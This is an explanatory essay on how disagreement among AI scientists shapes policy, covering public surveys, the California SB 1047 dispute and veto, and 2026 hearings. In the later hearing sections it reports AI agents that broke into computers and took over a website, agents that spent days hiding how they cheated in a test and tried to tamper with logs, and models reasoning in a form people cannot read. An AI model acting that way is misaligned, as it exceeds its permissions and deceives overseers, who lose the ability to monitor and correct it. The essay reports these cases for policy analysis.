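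People can become more worried about AI even when they hear objections. In March 2026, 89 people answered the same questions before and after a Harvard event at which Nate Soares argued that advanced AI could cause extinction and a moderator put counterarguments to him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of the risk rose from about 50% to about 70%, but the average rose by only six percentage points. Most respondents did not change their estimates, while 29 raised them and six lowered them. Those who had heard little about the subject before were the most likely to become more worried.

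So an audience that hears both sides may change its views, unlike the Bayesian official, whose view was the same after hearing from Hinton and LeCun. But Soares was the only advocate on the stage and is one of the study's two authors. Nobody of LeCun's standing argued the other side, and no comparison group heard a different event. The study is therefore better evidence of how a persuasive talk affects an audience than of how a split between experts does.

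Trust in the scientists may affect how people respond to their disagreement. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* describes surveys in which Americans rated AI scientists below climate scientists and scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI science lacked prudence and was causing unintended consequences. Opinions did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, and they differed less by political party than opinions of climate science did.

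Low trust could reverse the usual effect of a consensus. In an experiment by Aklin and Urpelainen that Gustafson and Rice describe, people read that 60%, 80% or 98% of experts agreed about an environmental policy. Higher agreement raised support for the policy among people who trusted scientists and lowered it among people who did not, possibly because near-unanimity looked like collusion. If AI researchers ever agreed that the danger was serious, some of the public might react the same way. People who think AI scientists are careless might welcome rules for them, whatever the scientists recommend.

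Many people want governments to take AI risk seriously even though the experts are divided. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The poll took place two months after Hinton and Bengio signed a statement with the same wording and Ng publicly disagreed. A year later, only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed.

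Trippenbach and colleagues report that much research finds broad public support for strong AI regulation. They also cite a 2025 European survey in which 84% wanted careful management of AI at work, to protect privacy and keep decisions transparent. But in their own survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Politicians can safely ignore a popular measure if few people base their vote on it. Disagreement among experts may be one reason AI ranks so low, but the polls cannot test this because everyone who answered them had lived with the same public dispute.

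### How far urns and climate carry over

The urn experiments isolate one feature of expert conflict by removing most of what an official would use to resolve it. The experts were anonymous and gave no reasons. An official can ask LeCun why he expects progress to be slow, check what he predicted last year and put Hinton's objections to him. That should make officials less helpless than the participants in Paris, but it may also make them more inclined to pick the expert whose conclusion suits them.

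The bets also had a small, fixed prize and affected nobody else. An official deciding on an AI law has to consider voters, companies and colleagues, and may fear blame for a harmful rule more than blame for a disaster that other governments also failed to prevent. The experiments can show that people dislike unknown odds, but not how strong that dislike is compared with these pressures.

Climate policy is a closer comparison because officials in that field also depend on forecasts they cannot check. But climate models share the same basic physics, and their forecasts for a given path of emissions fall within a range that fits on a single chart. Scientists cannot yet run comparable models of AI taking control. Climate negotiators had also worked with such forecasts for years, while many officials who deal with AI are seeing P(doom) figures for the first time. These officials may hold their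 first estimates less firmly than the negotiators did, in which case the order in which they hear the experts would matter more.

The finding that the form of advice matters is probably the most transferable, because it appears in several different settings. Students in Paris reacted differently to conflicting estimates than to a range with the same midpoint, policymakers used a chart more when it showed every model, and the public was usually more forgiving of a range than of a dispute between experts. The size of these effects could be quite different for AI.

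### The experiment that would fill the gap

None of these experiments varied how much AI scientists agree and then measured support for regulating AI. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. *What policymakers want* (2026) tested how 1,713 local policymakers across the United States, recruited in November 2025, weigh different kinds of evidence. A study of that size could give each participant one of four briefings about two equally qualified scientists, openly described as hypothetical.

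| Briefing | What the two scientists say about the chance of an AI catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Both say 10% |
| Shared uncertainty | Both say it is between 0% and 20% |
| Conflict | One says 0% and the other says 20% |
| Comparison group | The briefing gives no estimates |

Participants would then say whether they supported more research funding, mandatory incident reports, licences for frontier models and a ban on superintelligence. They would also say whether the government should wait for better evidence. With about 430 people in each group, the researchers would have a good chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points between any two briefings. They might need a larger sample to detect effects as small as the ones Lee found.

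The most useful comparison would be between experts who conflict and experts who share the same uncertainty, because the midpoint is the same and only the disagreement differs. If conflict raised support for research and for waiting, officials would be treating it as real uncertainty. If it lowered support for every measure, including research, they would be treating it as a reason to set the risk aside. If support for incident reports held steady while support for licences and a ban fell, they would be hedging.

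A second experiment could use the real dispute. One group would read short statements by Hinton and LeCun, with their reasons, and another would see a chart of all the estimates from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Both briefings would be accurate, so the researchers would not have to deceive anyone. They should test officials and the public separately, since the climate charts affected policymakers and students differently. They should also repeat the questions some weeks later, because legislators often vote on a bill long after hearing the experts.

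## The rival letters over California's SB 1047 and the governor's veto

In the summer of 2024, the scientists argued over California's Senate Bill 1047. The bill, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. Hinton, Bengio and Russell urged California to adopt it, while LeCun, Ng and Li opposed it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. There are enough documents from the dispute to check whether the disagreement among scientists stopped the bill.

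### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations) at a computing cost of more than $100 million. The operations threshold was about ten times the computing power used to train any model that existed in June 2024, according to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis written for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, also counted as a developer.

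The bill covered catastrophic risks, including disasters that did not threaten humanity as a whole. Its definition of "critical harm" included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. It also included harm on that scale by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime. The bill excluded harm from information that people could reasonably find elsewhere, which was a rough way of regulating only marginal risk.

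Before training a model, the developer had to write a safety plan, publish a redacted copy and secure the model against theft. It also had to be able to shut down the model and any copies under its control. The developer had to test the model for critical harms before releasing it, and the bill prohibited the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing one. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

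The bill would have let the attorney general sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, on top of any damages. Harm alone would not have proved a violation, because the central duty was to take reasonable care.

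### How amendments changed it

Legislators had narrowed the bill considerably by then. *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, from the California Senate Judiciary Committee, describes an earlier version that set no minimum cost and covered some models trained with less computing power. In June the Assembly committee removed an exemption for developers who certified before training that a model would be harmless. The California Chamber of Commerce had pointed out that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The committee also required outside audits and limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled.

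The August amendments weakened the bill further. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who supported the bill, quoted the ethicist Carissa Véliz's list of what was lost. Developers no longer had to certify their safety tests under penalty of perjury or give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, and the state would not create a new agency to monitor them. Véliz also said that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligence before a catastrophe, which was a slight overstatement because the final text still allowed penalties for an imminent threat.

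The changes won over few opponents. Ng said some of them made the bill "less bad" but still harmful. Anthropic, which had opposed an earlier version, concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but never formally endorsed it.

### What the two sides wrote

On 6 August, Li (2024) warned in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* that the bill would punish developers, shackle open-source work and cripple academic research. The next day, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, founded Creative Commons, so he was not opposed to open sharing.

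Bengio replied directly to Li on 15 August in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), an article that Wiener's office helped to place. Two weeks later, Ng argued against the bill in TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024). LeCun had endorsed an earlier argument by Ng in July, writing in a post reproduced by Fortune (2024) that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI".

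| Question | For the bill | Against the bill |
|---|---|---|
| How serious is the danger? | The four professors: uncertain in nature and timing, but probable enough to justify safety tests | Ng: the harms are "hypothetical" |
| How heavy is the burden? | The four professors: lighter than similar rules in Europe and China | Ng: companies will need "armies of lawyers" |
| What happens to open models? | Bengio: openness is valuable but not good in all circumstances | Li: a shutdown duty will "devastate" the open-source community |
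| Who should answer for misuse? | Bengio: developers should test models and take precautions before release | Ng: regulate the applications, because developers cannot control them |

In her article, Li argued that the bill would do damage without solving the problems it targeted, and that it ignored bias and deepfakes, but she did not dispute the warnings of catastrophe. The *Open Letter* that asked Newsom for a veto also did not say the danger was small. It called for laws "grounded in evidence" and warned about the effect on open-source development, investment and small businesses.

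By mid-September the veto letter listed 228 signatories, though at least four people appear twice. The list begins with three Berkeley computer scientists and includes LeCun, who signed as a professor at New York University without mentioning his job at Meta. Founders, investors and engineers far outnumber academics. One signatory, John Bradley of Presidio Technology Partners, argued that there was "enough disagreement" for California to pause the effort.

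The supporters' most notable later statement was a 9 September letter from over 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, which Hinton endorsed. VentureBeat reported LeCun's reply that many supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do because of inexperience and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead". These explanations hardly fit Hinton, who had decades of experience and no longer worked for an AI company. LeCun's implied forecast also looks poor given what AI agents did in mathematics two years later.

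### Contradictions that the bill's text can settle

Li wrote that every model above the threshold would need a "kill switch", so developers would worry that their downloaded programs might be deleted. Bengio replied that the duty applied only to models under the developer's control. The final text supports Bengio. In June, seven weeks before Li's article, the Assembly committee had also told open-source developers that downloaded models would contain no such switch. But the committee's draft definition was less clear than the final one because it listed "a covered model" without adding that the developer had to control it.

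The two sides also described liability differently. Li argued that developers could not predict every use of a model, and Ng argued that they could not guarantee that nobody would misuse it. Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the bill did not require developers to do either, only to take reasonable safeguards against a few extreme harms.

But the critics had a stronger point about altered models, and the Assembly committee, which backed the bill, had raised it too. If somebody fine-tuned a model for less than the threshold, the original developer remained responsible for precautions against what the altered copy might do. The committee noted that OpenAI's models behave differently after fine-tuning on as little as 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text), while leaked figures suggested that GPT-4's original training had used 13 trillion, or 65 million times as many. The committee doubted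 that a developer could guarantee safety under those conditions. The later change to "reasonable care" made the duty easier to meet but did not remove the problem.

The professors' letter was also misleading in one respect. They wrote that the bill relied on companies' own assessments of risk, although the June amendments had already added compulsory outside audits.

It is impossible to tell from the bill's text whether it would have killed open-source AI. The four professors pointed out that only the largest start-ups could afford $100 million to train a model. Li acknowledged that academic models fell below the threshold, but students and researchers depend on the models that large companies publish. If Meta had stopped publishing its best models to avoid liability, academics would have lost access to them without being subject to the bill. LeCun predicted that AI start-ups would "just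 die" without open-source AI, according to The Nation (2024). Bengio thought that the bill left room for open models but conceded that compliance would be demanding for much more advanced ones.

### Contradictions about values

Ng compared AI to an electric motor, which can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The motor's maker cannot know how it will be used, so Ng wanted legislators to regulate the products built with it rather than the motor. This works when the regulator can reach whoever builds the harmful product. A company that sells medical software would obey rules about it, but a terrorist who adapts a published model would ignore rules against misusing it. Bengio therefore wanted precautions before release. He cited an open model that nobody could recall, although people were using it to generate child sexual abuse images in violation of its terms of use.

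Choosing between the rival letters means deciding how much to value openness. A legislator could accept all of Bengio's facts and still think that the benefits of free access to powerful models justify tolerating some misuse. Bengio answered that voters should make that choice through their representatives rather than leave it to the most reckless company.

They also disagreed about what to do with an uncertain risk. The four professors argued for hedging against it, and said that if the dangers were science fiction, companies should not object to being held responsible for them. That is a better argument for liability than for audits and safety plans, which cost money even if nothing goes wrong. Ng wanted the government to pay for research into unidentified harms and then regulate the applications that caused them.

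### The votes and the veto message

The Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved the changes the next day. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which told the supporters' story from anonymous sources, gives the Assembly vote as 49 to 15 and the final Senate vote as 29 to 9. On either count, legislators backed the bill by about three to one, despite weeks of public argument among the scientists.

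In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected to the way the bill selected models. He wrote that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He added that the bill would impose strict standards on a large system's most basic functions, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting.

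Newsom's objection that small models could also be dangerous implies a broader law, which hardly any opponent of the bill wanted. Li and Ng, for example, had complained about burdens on small developers. The objection is also a conjecture, and Newsom gave no evidence for it, though he demanded evidence from others in the same message.

Newsom called adaptability "critical" for a technology in its infancy. The bill did require a state agency to update the computing thresholds every year from 2027, but the agency could not lower the $100 million minimum training cost. If developers learned to train a dangerous model for $20 million, the state would need new legislation to cover it, a gap the Assembly committee had also noticed.

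Newsom wrote that a California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He refused to settle for one "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, presumably a study of how its capabilities are developing. He did not say what finding would justify regulation, so nobody could tell when his condition had been met.

The only debate Newsom described was whether to regulate models by their size or by their actual risks. He did not mention any disagreement among scientists or name any of them. He disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve" and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

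Supporters of the bill found Newsom's reasoning hard to follow. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Scott Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The blogger Zvi noted that Newsom wanted developers to adopt safety protocols, which was the bill's main requirement.

### What caused the veto

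The best evidence that the split mattered comes from Newsom, who told the Los Angeles Times in September that the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were. He added, "It's divided so many folks" (Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*). Disagreement among eminent scientists could well influence a governor who feels that way. But the "folks" also included film stars, technology companies and members of his own party, and he did not single out the scientists.

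There is more evidence of industry lobbying. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) described an intense campaign by technology companies, and OpenAI openly urged Newsom not to sign. Astral Codex Ten blames donors, above all the investor Ron Conway, who gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and apparently lobbied against the bill. The donation shows that Conway had access and goodwill, but not that he obtained the veto. The blog's sources were disappointed supporters of the bill, and its author admits that he does not fully understand why Conway opposed it. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported the bill, so the industry was not united.

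Eight members of Congress urged a veto in August, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", according to Fortune (2024). Newsom also called it "well-intentioned", but politicians use that phrase about most bills they reject. Opposition from senior figures in his own party would have made a veto safer for him. Wiener was interested in Pelosi's seat in Congress and might have had to run against her daughter, which may have given Pelosi another motive but isn't evidence of Newsom's.

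In the third paragraph of his veto message, the governor notes that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024) gives the same figure and mentions a partnership the state had made with the chipmaker Nvidia a month earlier. This shows that he cared about keeping the companies, but he was also willing to regulate them, as he had signed 17 other AI bills in the previous 30 days. Most of those bills concerned particular uses, such as election deepfakes, and threatened the largest developers much less.

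These explanations overlap, because the bill's opponents relied on the scientists who agreed with them. The members of Congress sided with Li. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, promoted her article the day after it appeared, in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. Chamber of Progress, an industry group, collected similar statements from other researchers and developers in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. If Li, LeCun and Ng had supported the bill, the companies would still have had commercial reasons to oppose it, but would have found it much harder to present their objections as scientific.

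A law that Newsom signed in September 2025 is also evidence against the split as the main cause of the veto. It required large AI developers to disclose more about safety, and the California Governor's Office (2025) announced it with a statement from Li and Newsom's other two advisers. Hinton and LeCun still disagreed as much as they had a year earlier, so disagreement about the danger cannot have been enough to make Newsom veto any law on frontier models, though it may have made him less willing to accept SB 1047's liability and release rules.

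Most plausibly, opposition from industry and his own party gave Newsom reasons to veto the bill, and the split among scientists made the veto easier to defend. No public document proves this. Drafts of the veto message, staff memos and a record of his calls that September could show whether he discussed the scientists' disagreement or only the companies' objections.

### The governor's choice of advisers

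On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes would help the state develop "workable guardrails" for AI. Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Chayes is the dean of computing at Berkeley. By December the three were leading a working group on frontier models (Li, Cuéllar and Chayes, 2024, *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group*). Neither Russell nor any other signatory of the professors' letter was among the three.

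Critics objected that Newsom had vetoed the bill and then turned to Li, one of its best-known opponents, for advice. Astral Codex Ten quotes a complaint that neither Li's article nor the politicians who cited it had mentioned her start-up, World Labs. The company had raised $230 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that campaigned hardest in public against the bill. The bill would have barred members of its oversight board from holding a financial interest in any company the board regulated. That rule would have excluded Li only if the board regulated World Labs or another company in which she had a stake.

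The appointment was reasonable in some respects. Li had ended her article by offering to help Wiener write a better law. She had also worked with the administration before the dispute and spoke at the governor's AI summit in May 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The governor's office presented the appointments as a continuation of that partnership. Cuéllar said when he was appointed that frontier AI brings "real risks", so the group did not begin by dismissing the danger. Even Wiener, whose bill the governor had vetoed, said that he looked forward to working with the group.

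Those points answer the suspicion that Newsom chose Li as a reward, but they don't answer the objection about balance. He could have appointed Li and Russell together and asked them to explain in writing where they disagreed and what evidence would change their minds. Instead, the state began its study of the evidence with a prominent opponent of the bill and none of the scientists who had publicly supported it.

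## How lawmakers and officials weighed conflicting warnings

Legislators can question rival scientists in public, which Newsom never had to do. A hearing is the best opportunity most legislators get to make two opposing experts answer each other, but they have rarely used it that way. In the main US proceedings since 2023, the witnesses mostly came from one side, or the two sides spoke on different days.

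### The US Senate in 2023

Bengio, Russell and Amodei testified together on 25 July 2023 before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley. All three considered the danger serious. Russell's proposals included a compulsory "kill switch" for any system that broke into other computers or copied itself. Three years later, OpenAI's agents broke into other computers.

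LeCun testified eight weeks after Bengio and Russell, at a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing on national security. He defended the open release of AI models, and neither Bengio nor Russell was there to reply. Eleven days before he testified, Blumenthal and Hawley had published a framework for a law that would license developers of the most advanced models and make companies liable for harm. The law would have been a fairly costly precaution, but Congress never enacted it.

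The Senate came closest to a confrontation between the two sides on 6 December 2023, when Majority Leader Chuck Schumer hosted a forum on "doomsday scenarios". Andrew Ng and Malo Bourgon, who contradicted each other in their written statements, both took part. The forum was private, so outsiders cannot tell whether either man answered the other's arguments.

Schumer and three colleagues published a policy roadmap the following May. They asked Senate committees to define human-level AI with the help of experts, establish how likely it was and how large its risks would be, and then base a policy on the answers. They also wanted at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research. The senators treated the scientists' disagreement as real uncertainty but set no deadline for resolving it.

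### The House of Lords and the Canadian committees

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee tried to express the disagreement in terms officials could use. It heard 41 witnesses before publishing *Large language models and generative AI* in February 2024. The committee judged it "almost certain" that existential risks would not materialise within three years and "highly likely" that they would not within ten. It wanted the government to pay more attention to opportunities and nearer-term risks.

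The peers' statement that AI was "highly likely" not to cause extinction within a decade allows for more danger than it seems to. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" to mean roughly 80% to 90%. If the peers used it the same way, they left a 10% to 20% chance of extinction, at least as high as the 10% that Hinton later called "not unreasonable". They probably did not intend this. They were more cautious about smaller catastrophes, and asked the government to identify warning signs and plan compulsory safety tests for high-risk models. Britain still had no general AI law when another parliamentary committee asked for one in 2026.

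In Canada, the MP Matthew Green relayed the sceptics' case to Bengio at a House of Commons ethics committee meeting in September 2024. Bengio argued that the disagreement was a reason to hedge, but he did not treat the extreme scenarios as mere speculation. He told members that "computer science arguments" explained how AI could turn against people, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. The exchange ended as he was starting to say what he would do with more time, and members had not heard enough to judge those arguments.

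Canada's first AI bill lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued. Bengio and the law professor Michael Geist both advised the Commons industry committee in March 2026, but they disagreed more about how quickly to legislate than about whether AI could end humanity.

### A resignation in September 2026

Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* on September 4, 2026, that Congress was doing little about AI safety. The Senate was in recess until the 14th. The attack on Hugging Face was already public, and Reuters had just revealed that OpenAI agents had also taken over a German website in May. OpenAI officials had known about the German incident for weeks without announcing it.

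On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote on X that AI developers sincerely thought their technology might kill everyone before 2030. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. The post passed 150 million views within days, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026).

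Coxon had worked in AI research for about three years but had been at Anthropic for only four months. He left two months before he would have received his shares, which made it harder to dismiss his warning as an attempt to raise the company's value.

Two of Coxon's former colleagues at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. If Marks is right, the alarm is not due to inexperience, the explanation LeCun had suggested when AI employees supported SB 1047.

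The posts were good evidence that many insiders were sincerely afraid, but weaker evidence about the danger, because Coxon and Hubinger mostly reported beliefs that nobody outside the companies could check. Legislators needed to know what staff inside the companies had seen that made them so worried.

### The Pentagon and the president

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, responded to Coxon two days later at a defence conference. He said that fears of data centres and change had "coalesced in one well-written tweet", and that markets, cooperation within the industry and contact with government could reduce the harms (Claims Journal, *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning*, 2026). In the reported remarks, he gave no reason to think that AI would stay under control.

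Michael was also in a dispute with Anthropic, Coxon's former employer. The company had demanded extra safeguards on military use of its AI, and Michael had helped lead the negotiations until they collapsed. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a threat to the US supply chain, and Anthropic sued. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from the company. Both the dispute and Michael's job, which was to get the armed forces to adopt AI faster, gave him reasons unrelated to the science to play down the warning.

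President Trump told reporters the same day that he had no concerns about extinction. He worried instead about losing to China, and he put the US lead at about a year, according to Constantin.

Trump went much further on 14 September, after Amodei had called for slower development and Altman and Elon Musk had agreed. In six posts he called the danger a hoax, compared it to global warming and the investigation into his links with Russia, and said that people who opposed AI were traitors (RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026)). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also phoned Jensen Huang during a live interview, and the two agreed that the alarm was excessive, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

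Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested rules that would bankrupt them. Ng's charge of regulatory capture also makes those leaders look bad, but it implies that the rules would ruin their smaller competitors instead.

In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) described the posts as a partisan retelling of a complicated debate. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had already blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest wave of warnings was a coordinated operation tied to the election. This theory does not explain why Hubinger and Marks were warning about their own employer's products.

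### Congress after the warning

Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within three days of Coxon's post, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Most were Democrats, but the Florida Republican Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session on AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill that would require developers to build in a switch that lets a person turn an AI system off. His Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, was more cautious and wanted AI to "flourish" under prudent rules. A mandatory switch is a fairly modest precaution, which may be why two members with different levels of alarm could support it. It would help only if people noticed the danger in time and the system could not interfere with the switch.

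Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, an idea Lieu had also raised privately. The committee could hire specialists and question opposing scientists for months instead of an afternoon. Some members objected that it would take work from their own committees.

One senior committee Democrat, who spoke anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who presented such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported a select committee because it could study AI so that other committees' staff would not have to.

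A legislator who had heard 50 extreme warnings, none of which came true, would have reason to be wary of the next one. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet, would still give that warning a 1 in 52 chance of coming true, or about 2%. That is far below Hubinger's figure but nearly 200,000 times Ng's. The rule is crude because it treats all warnings alike, and the legislator should also ask whether this one is better supported. Someone who discounts warnings because they are extreme will pay the least attention to the largest dangers.

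Republican leaders controlled both chambers and showed little urgency. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of them for a narrow bill on data centres. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won a majority.

The Senate Commerce Committee had been negotiating a bipartisan bill. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI supported the talks, but Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the resulting bill would let companies police themselves. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The dispute Gold and Wu describe was over who would enforce the rules, and senators could have had that dispute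 even if every scientist agreed about the danger.

### One private briefing and two public hearings

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, invited colleagues from both parties to a private one-hour briefing on 16 September. The speakers were Hinton, Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Stan (2026) noted in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that no AI company was on the programme. The programme also included no scientist who doubts the danger. Ng's dismissive interview came the next day, so senators at the briefing could not put his objections to Hinton.

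Tegmark came away encouraged and called for an "FDA for AI", referring to the US agency that approves medicines (Cirrone (2026), *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). According to Pergram (2026), in *Congress faces a crisis*, Hinton warned that Congress had a year at most to act, but gridlock and the approaching elections made that difficult.

A week after the briefing, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. The two men had announced the bill by 4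 September, so neither the briefing nor Coxon's post can have inspired it.

Hawley, who had questioned Bengio and Russell in 2023, chaired a public hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September. Altman declined his invitation. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes five witnesses, none of whom defended LeCun's or Ng's position on extinction.

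Chris Painter, who heads the testing organisation METR, gave facts of the kind Coxon's post had lacked. He testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test, and that the agents involved had spent days hiding how they cheated, partly by trying to tamper with the logs. Gallego asked Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, how soon models would reason in a form people could not read. Hobbhahn replied "minus 12 months", because researchers had already seen it in an OpenAI model, and said he knew of no reliable technical solution.

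Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI partly because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly, estimated about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate their own research by the end of 2028. He complained that METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents and had been allowed just six days on OpenAI's premises (Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He wanted more disclosure, and he wanted the government to push OpenAI and Anthropic to use less of their computing power for AI research, perhaps 10% instead of about half. Disclosure would make sense even to someone who doubts that automated research is dangerous, but the cut in computing power would be hard to justify to them.

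One failed attack was consistent with LeCun's view that good engineering prevents disasters. Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos said an attacker used AI to try thousands of passwords at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, but failed because the utility had changed its default credentials. Gaudette added that many small US utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks, so they may not have the good engineering they need.

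The senators disagreed mainly about China. Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, both worried that China would keep going if the United States slowed down. Gallego doubted that a government that restricts the internet so tightly would let AI agents operate unchecked. His view had some support from a warning two weeks earlier by China's minister of state security, who said that AI endangered the country's national security.

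New York's city council held a larger hearing on 5 October to consider a package of AI bills. Coxon testified voluntarily that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path. The council had subpoenaed Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, who put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. These high estimates came from people who had left AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not say how large the risk was, according to *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026).

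### A softer tone from the White House

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a different position from the president in an interview published on 3 October. He criticised AI leaders for "alarmism without solutions" but accepted that there were risks and said the companies were responsible for managing them. When the interviewer mentioned executives who wanted regulation, Bessent answered that they should slow down, but he also insisted that the United States could not lose its lead over China (Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*), which left companies with conflicting guidance.

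Bessent had discussed rogue agents with China's vice premier in September, and the administration planned to propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents. The system could be valuable if Hinton is right, and it would have little downside if LeCun is. But Trump had said days before that he did not want an AI safety deal with Beijing.

The president softened over the following weeks. On 4 October he announced an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he told reporters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that month, he said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

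His policy changed less than his tone. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Scientists had not settled any part of their dispute since September. AI had become a political liability before the elections, and China was now willing to talk, so politics and diplomacy explain the change better than new scientific advice.

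### Two British committees in 2026

On 14 September, the day of Trump's posts, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single regulator. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) addresses problems that exist regardless of which scientists are right about extinction. It concentrates on harms that are already happening, such as sexualised deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities. It also objects that AI developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems.

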